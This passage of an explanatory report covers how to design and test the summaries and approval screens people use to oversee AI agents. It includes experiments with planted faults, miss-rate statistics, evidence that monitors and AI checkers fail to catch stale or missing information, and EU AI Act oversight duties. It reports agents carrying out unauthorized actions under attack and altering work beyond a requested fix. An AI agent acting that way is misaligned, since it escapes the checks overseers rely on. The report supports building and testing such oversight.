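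The approval rate for legitimate requests was also about 6 points lower with the Ledger than with the plain prompt. Whether the Ledger is still the better choice depends on how common unsafe requests are. At the study's approval rates, and with the earlier losses of 100 for approving a harmful action and 10 for holding a harmless one, the Ledger beats the plain prompt only if more than about 2% of requests are unsafe. If a harmful approval is a thousand times as bad as a needless hold, as at the clinics, that threshold falls to about one request in 5,000. Approval fatigue would probably change the approval rates in practice, but it still makes sense to reserve the longer screen for actions that could do serious damage.

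The Ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the Ledger. One sentence may be too short to describe a file that passed through three others before reaching the auditor. The paper suggests a small diagram of the file's lineage, such as "invoice rows → merged table → report.csv → auditor". Wu and colleagues' results give this some support, because their graph did best with errors in how data moved.

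All the consequence statements in the study were correct. In separate tests without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. If the monitor missed a violation, the screen would wrongly reassure the reviewer. Only a test with deliberately wrong summaries would show how often she would notice. The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it had lineage, and 48 when it did not.

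The monitor can also block actions by itself. When it blocked everything it classified as a violation or unknown, one agent carried out 6 unauthorized actions in 120 attacks instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate jobs instead of 104. With part of the log missing, completion of legitimate jobs fell to 77%. It is better to let software block the clear violations and, as the paper proposes, send the unknown cases to a person with the missing evidence named.

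### A layout from top to bottom

Designers have no established product to copy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. The layout below combines the designs in this section and has room for everything on the always-show list. It uses the clinics' first deletion request and the aquarium question as examples.

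| Part of the screen | Approving the deletion | Reviewing the aquarium answer | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The person's own words | "Delete patients with no treatment for seven years. Keep anything under legal hold." | The question as the user typed it | Judgment: the Ledger included this, but nobody tested it separately |
| 2. The exact action or answer | Delete 41,200 records from the patient database | The saving in dollars | Evidence: exact details went with a fall in unsafe approvals from 55% to 43% |
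| 3. Requirements | No treatment: contradicted, 3 of 200 sampled patients are active. No legal hold: unknown, southern register not searched | Pass price: found. Youth ticket price: not found | Mixed evidence: people found errors faster but became too confident |
| 4. Assumptions | "No online booking" means "no treatment" | The family lives outside Washington State | Participants' comments, and two people who found errors this way |
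| 5. The consequence | The list came from online bookings only. Deleting it would permanently remove about 600 current patients, and the backup may be empty | The saving depends on a youth price that the agent estimated | Weak evidence for approvals; judgment for finished work |
| 6. Choices | Hold, ask for a check, or approve | Correct, ask for a check, or accept | Judgment: some participants wanted more than "accept" and "reject" |

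Every line should link to the relevant place in the evidence behind it, with the agent's filters still applied. There is good evidence that this speeds up review, but only weak evidence that it makes review more accurate.

The fifth part should also state whether anyone can undo the action. This recommendation is mainly a judgment based on the harm permanent mistakes can do, but the people in *Let the Agent Do It?* also cared about whether an action could be undone, whether it matched their request, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

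The consequence goes directly above the buttons, as in the Ledger, because even a reviewer who skims has to look there. Putting it first might work as well, but nobody has compared the two. If the request doesn't fit on one screen, the consequence and the buttons should stay visible together.

A summary of corrected work also needs to show what changed since the last version. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something they hadn't asked it to. Software can compare the two versions and list the differences at the top, starting with any outside the requested fix. If an agent was asked to correct the youth price and also changed the number of visits, the first line should be "Also changed: 4 visits is now 3."

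## Testing a summary design before and during use

The studies of approval screens and review layouts had between 8 and 80 participants, and their tasks may differ from the ones designers have in mind. Designers therefore need to test their own summaries on the people who will use them, before release and again once the system is running.

### A test plan

The main test compares what people decide from the summary with what similar people decide from the full record:

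1. Collect cases with known right decisions, including some that reviewers should approve and some that they should refuse.
2. Have one group of reviewers decide each case from the full record, and a matched group decide it from the summary.
3. Measure wrong approvals, wrong refusals, time and confidence.
4. Restore omitted facts to find out which ones caused the mistakes.
5. Change the design and test it again on new cases.

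The best test cases are past ones with known outcomes. For new kinds of job, two experts can read the full record without a time limit and agree on a decision. Before seeing the summary, they should also write down which facts the decision depends on.

An existing summary is a poor answer key, even if an expert wrote it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' notes from two collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The researchers therefore built their answer key from the transcripts.

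No reviewer should judge the same case from both the full record and the summary, because they would remember it. With 40 cases, one group can read the records for cases 1–20 and the summaries for cases 21–40, while the other group does the reverse. If one group happens to be more careful, that affects the results for records and summaries equally. Reviewers need enough time to read the full records, or the test will only compare reading a summary with skimming a record.

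These invented results show why the measures belong together:

| | Full record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 10% | 14% |
| Sound requests refused | 12% | 6% |
| Average time | 25 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Confidence when wrong, from 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Suppose 5% of requests are unsafe, and the losses are still 100 for a harmful approval and 10 for a needless refusal. The average loss per request is 1.64 with the record and 1.27 with the summary, so the summary is better even before counting the time it saves. If the loss from a harmful approval is 1,000, the averages are 6.14 with the record and 7.57 with the summary, so the record is better unless the saved time is worth more than the difference. The last row is concerning in either case, because people who feel sure of a wrong answer won't ask for a second opinion.

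*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a way to weigh time saved against extra errors when people disagree about how serious an error is. It divides the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through 3 extra errors per 100 tasks saves 18/0.03 = 600 minutes for each extra error. Anyone who would work more than ten hours to prevent one error would be better off without the tool.

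To find which omitted facts caused the mistakes, the designer takes the cases that people judged correctly from the record but incorrectly from the summary. She restores one omitted fact at a time and shows each version to new reviewers. A control version adds an irrelevant fact of the same length, since any change might make reviewers read more carefully. Testing every fact on people is expensive, so a language model can do the first screening, as in the add-back test on company filings.

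Restoring omitted facts to the summary one at a time will miss those that matter only in combination, so the designer should also restore them all at once and then remove them one by one. If people still decide wrongly with every fact restored, the problem is probably the layout or the workload.

### Why easier measures mislead

Asking people whether they like a summary is much easier than finding out whether they decide well with it. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 AI responses to problems such as deciding whether an approaching object was a ship. On five-point scales, average ratings for plausibility and for how easily someone could act on the response were between 3.4 and 4.2. The average for how clearly the response showed its grounds was only 2.43, so responses can seem useful without giving a reader much to check. Agreement between raters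 was also low, between 0.04 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study didn't measure decisions, so it can't show how ratings relate to them.

Trust is no better, since Do and Geyer's participants trusted a system more when it hid its doubtful statements.

People can get faster simply because they stop checking. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One finds and fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, leaves both errors in, and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the second analyst did better, but someone else will have to deal with the errors.

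Lijo also tested an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. With the true error rate in its prompt, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used one model and no people, but it is a reason to be careful about printing an agent's claimed reliability on an approval request.

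Factual accuracy is not a substitute, because the clinics' first request would have scored 100%. The AI system's accuracy isn't enough either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

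### Planting faults

Ordinary cases may contain few of the faults that matter most, so a designer should plant some. Here are three for the clinics:

| Fault | What to plant | The clue that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Missing objection | The text gives two agents' recommendations to delete and omits the backup agent's objection | A line that software fills in: "3 agents reported" |
| Stale status | "Restore test passed", from before the clinics replaced the backup | The time of the test and the time of the new backup |
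| Confident false statement | "All legal-hold registers searched. None apply." | A link to the access log, which lists a rejected login |

Each fault needs a clue that a careful reviewer could find. If the screen showed no sign of the third agent, she could catch the omission only by reading the whole trace, so the test would mostly measure how often reviewers do that. That result would still be useful because it would show that the design needs a line counting the agents.

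Each faulty request also needs a sound version that is otherwise identical, judged by different reviewers. Refusing 80% of the faulty requests is impressive if reviewers refuse only 10% of the sound versions. If they refuse 75% of the sound versions, they are refusing most requests whether or not they are faulty.

Deleting a fact completely is difficult. In the notes Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts they considered removing appeared in more than one place. Of the 126 complete removals they attempted, only 71 passed a check that the fact was gone and the note still read naturally. A designer who deletes the backup agent's objection should therefore search the rest of the request for other mentions of the empty file.

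AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends a similar test called "forced error". In its example, an AI system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. The agency would allow it only in test environments, because planting errors in a live system could lead to real mistakes.

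### When faults are rare

Most tests contain far more faults than real work does, so reviewers can look more vigilant during a test than they will be on the job. When people search for something rare, they tend to miss a larger share of it. Researchers have found this prevalence effect in radiology and airport baggage screening.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of those images on average, even though they knew the percentage. A majority vote of seven people raised the miss rate slightly. If each person is more likely to miss a cell than to spot it, a majority is even more likely to miss it. A second or third approver may therefore add little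 protection against a rare fault.

Some of this shift is reasonable, because an ambiguous sign is more likely to be a false alarm when real faults are rare. But the shift is dangerous when missing a fault is far worse than raising a false alarm.

Practice with more frequent faults may help reviewers miss fewer of them. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform that mixes in images with known answers and tells people whether they judged those images correctly. Of the images without feedback, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the share was the same among the feedback images, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. This suggests training reviewers with many planted faults and immediate feedback, although participants in the study judged images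 rather than summaries.

A designer can compare two layouts with little reviewer time by making half the test requests faulty. To learn how well the better layout will work in use, she also needs a long test in which faults are rare. If 1% of requests are faulty, a test with 100 planted faults requires 10,000 requests. At 30 seconds per request, the review takes about 83 hours, or 100 minutes for each of 50 reviewers, who would each see two faults.

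### What a sample can prove

Suppose reviewers catch all 100 planted faults. If their true miss rate is *q*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Planted faults, all caught | The miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
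| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases. One miss in 100 would raise the limit from 3.0% to 4.7%.

The cases have to be independent. If ten people each judge ten faults, the 100 cases are not independent, because a careless person will miss several. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the 100 cases provide only as much information as about 100/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 36, independent cases, and the miss rate could be as high as about 8%. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault tested, so catching 100 stale statuses is no evidence that people would notice a missing objection.

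Comparing designs takes even more cases. A test needs about 460 independent unsafe requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one between the Ledger approval screen and the full log. The study of those screens had 120.

The same formula shows how much evidence an organization needs before it stops checking an agent's work. Suppose finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it wastes 600. In Lijo's model, the first minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that is there, and finding it saves 590 minutes. Checking therefore saves time on average if the fault rate is above 5/590, or 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below this, the organization would have to check 352 pieces of work and find no faults.

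### Checking summaries automatically

Software could check every summary, which no human reviewer has time to do. But it can make the same mistakes as the summary it checks.

In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses between given options in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. Jev read logs of people joining and leaving projects, along with a one-line summary of one person's current projects. Stale summaries left out that person's last change. Across all log lengths, Jev accepted 91% of correct summaries but rejected only 62% of stale ones.

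The researchers also tested Qwen3.8-27B, which can answer either in a single pass or after writing out its reasoning. These results are for logs of up to 8,000 tokens:

| Model | Correct summaries accepted | Stale summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, single pass | 92% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, single pass | 51% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 99% | 95% |

Reasoning seems to matter more than size here, since the last two rows come from the same model. Jev's size is not public.

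Rejection rates alone can make a checker look too good. If 50 of 1,000 status lines were stale, Jev would flag 35 of them and 76 of the 950 correct ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. Qwen with reasoning would flag about 47 stale lines and 10 correct ones.

Jev did much worse on long logs, rejecting at most 7% of the stale summaries when the logs were 16,000 to 20,000 tokens long and the summary omitted one of two changes. Sending only its least confident answers to a person wouldn't fix this, because Jev's confidence was a fairly good guide to the mistakes it made by itself but little better than chance for those it copied from a stale summary. These logs were artificial and contained simple facts, and an agent's trace is messier.

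Even reasoning models have difficulty detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight AI checker designs on pairs of medical notes that differed by one fault. The checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the fault was an added or altered fact, but in 50–63% when it was an omission, where chance is 50%.

Replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with narrower ones helped, but both methods tested still missed most of the notes with omissions. A checker that first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note, caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound ones. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%.

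For approval requests, the checker should start from the original trace and the list of items that must always appear. It can then check specific points, such as whether the request mentions the rejected login. A pass still proves little, so people need to review some of the requests that pass.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food benefits, shows the value of also checking cases that AI did not flag. When AI detected fewer errors than the main analysis assumed, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. In the combined method, flagged cases got no further review, so an error remained if the first reviewer failed to correct it. Samples should therefore include cases that a reviewer has supposedly fixed.

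### Sampling full records during use

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors. An organization should therefore regularly sample past requests and have someone decide them again from the full record, without knowing the original decision. The sample should include refused requests, to show how often people stop sound work.

Sampling permanent actions more heavily makes sense, but the results then need weighting. Suppose the clinics sample 1% of 10,000 routine requests and 20% of 500 permanent ones, which gives 100 records of each kind. They find two wrong decisions among the routine records and one among the permanent ones. Each routine record represents 100 requests and each permanent one represents five, so the estimate is 205 wrong decisions in 10,500, or 2.0%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 3 in 200, or 1.5%.

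Between samples, some changes suggest that a design no longer works as it did in the test:

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| People refuse or correct fewer requests | The agents have improved, or people have stopped reading | The error rate in sampled records |
| Review times fall and people rarely open the evidence | They know the work better, or they approve by habit | How many planted faults they catch in a test |
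| Evidence gaps disappear from requests | All checks now run, or the software that lists gaps has failed | A trace in which a check is known to have failed |
| People stop reporting near misses or asking for help | There are fewer problems, or reporting them has become costly | Private interviews and a sample of difficult cases |
| People object, but the work goes ahead | They lack the authority to stop it | What happened after each recent objection |

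Every sign except the last has an innocent explanation, so a dashboard of approval rates can't replace the samples. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at the quality of overrides, how often people escalate cases, near-miss reports, and whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. It calls oversight "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is present but can't in practice exercise independent judgment.

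Some changes should prompt a new test straight away, such as a different model writing the summaries, a new tool for the agents, or a kind of job that wasn't in the original cases.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For some systems, tests like these may also help to meet a legal duty. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article doesn't mention summaries or set a maximum miss rate, but it lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each item suggests a test:

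| What overseers must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies | Plant stale statuses and failed checks, and count the misses |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Plant confident false statements, and count how often people accept them |
| Interpret the output correctly | Show "No holds found in the northern register" and ask which registers the search covered |
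| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Include cases that people should refuse, and confirm that the refusal takes effect |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Press "stop" during a trial job, and check that every agent has stopped and the data are intact |

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A test should therefore check that the second person can't see the first person's answer.

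AESIA's guide lists the forced-error test as one way to address automation bias. The provider builds the test mode, and the organization using the system runs it before release and in training. The guide isn't legally binding, and good results wouldn't prove compliance, but they would be better evidence than a document stating that a person approves every decision.

The 2026 amendment postponed the duty in Article 14 without changing the article's wording. The duty now applies from December 2, 2027, to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028, to AI systems in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without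 such changes.
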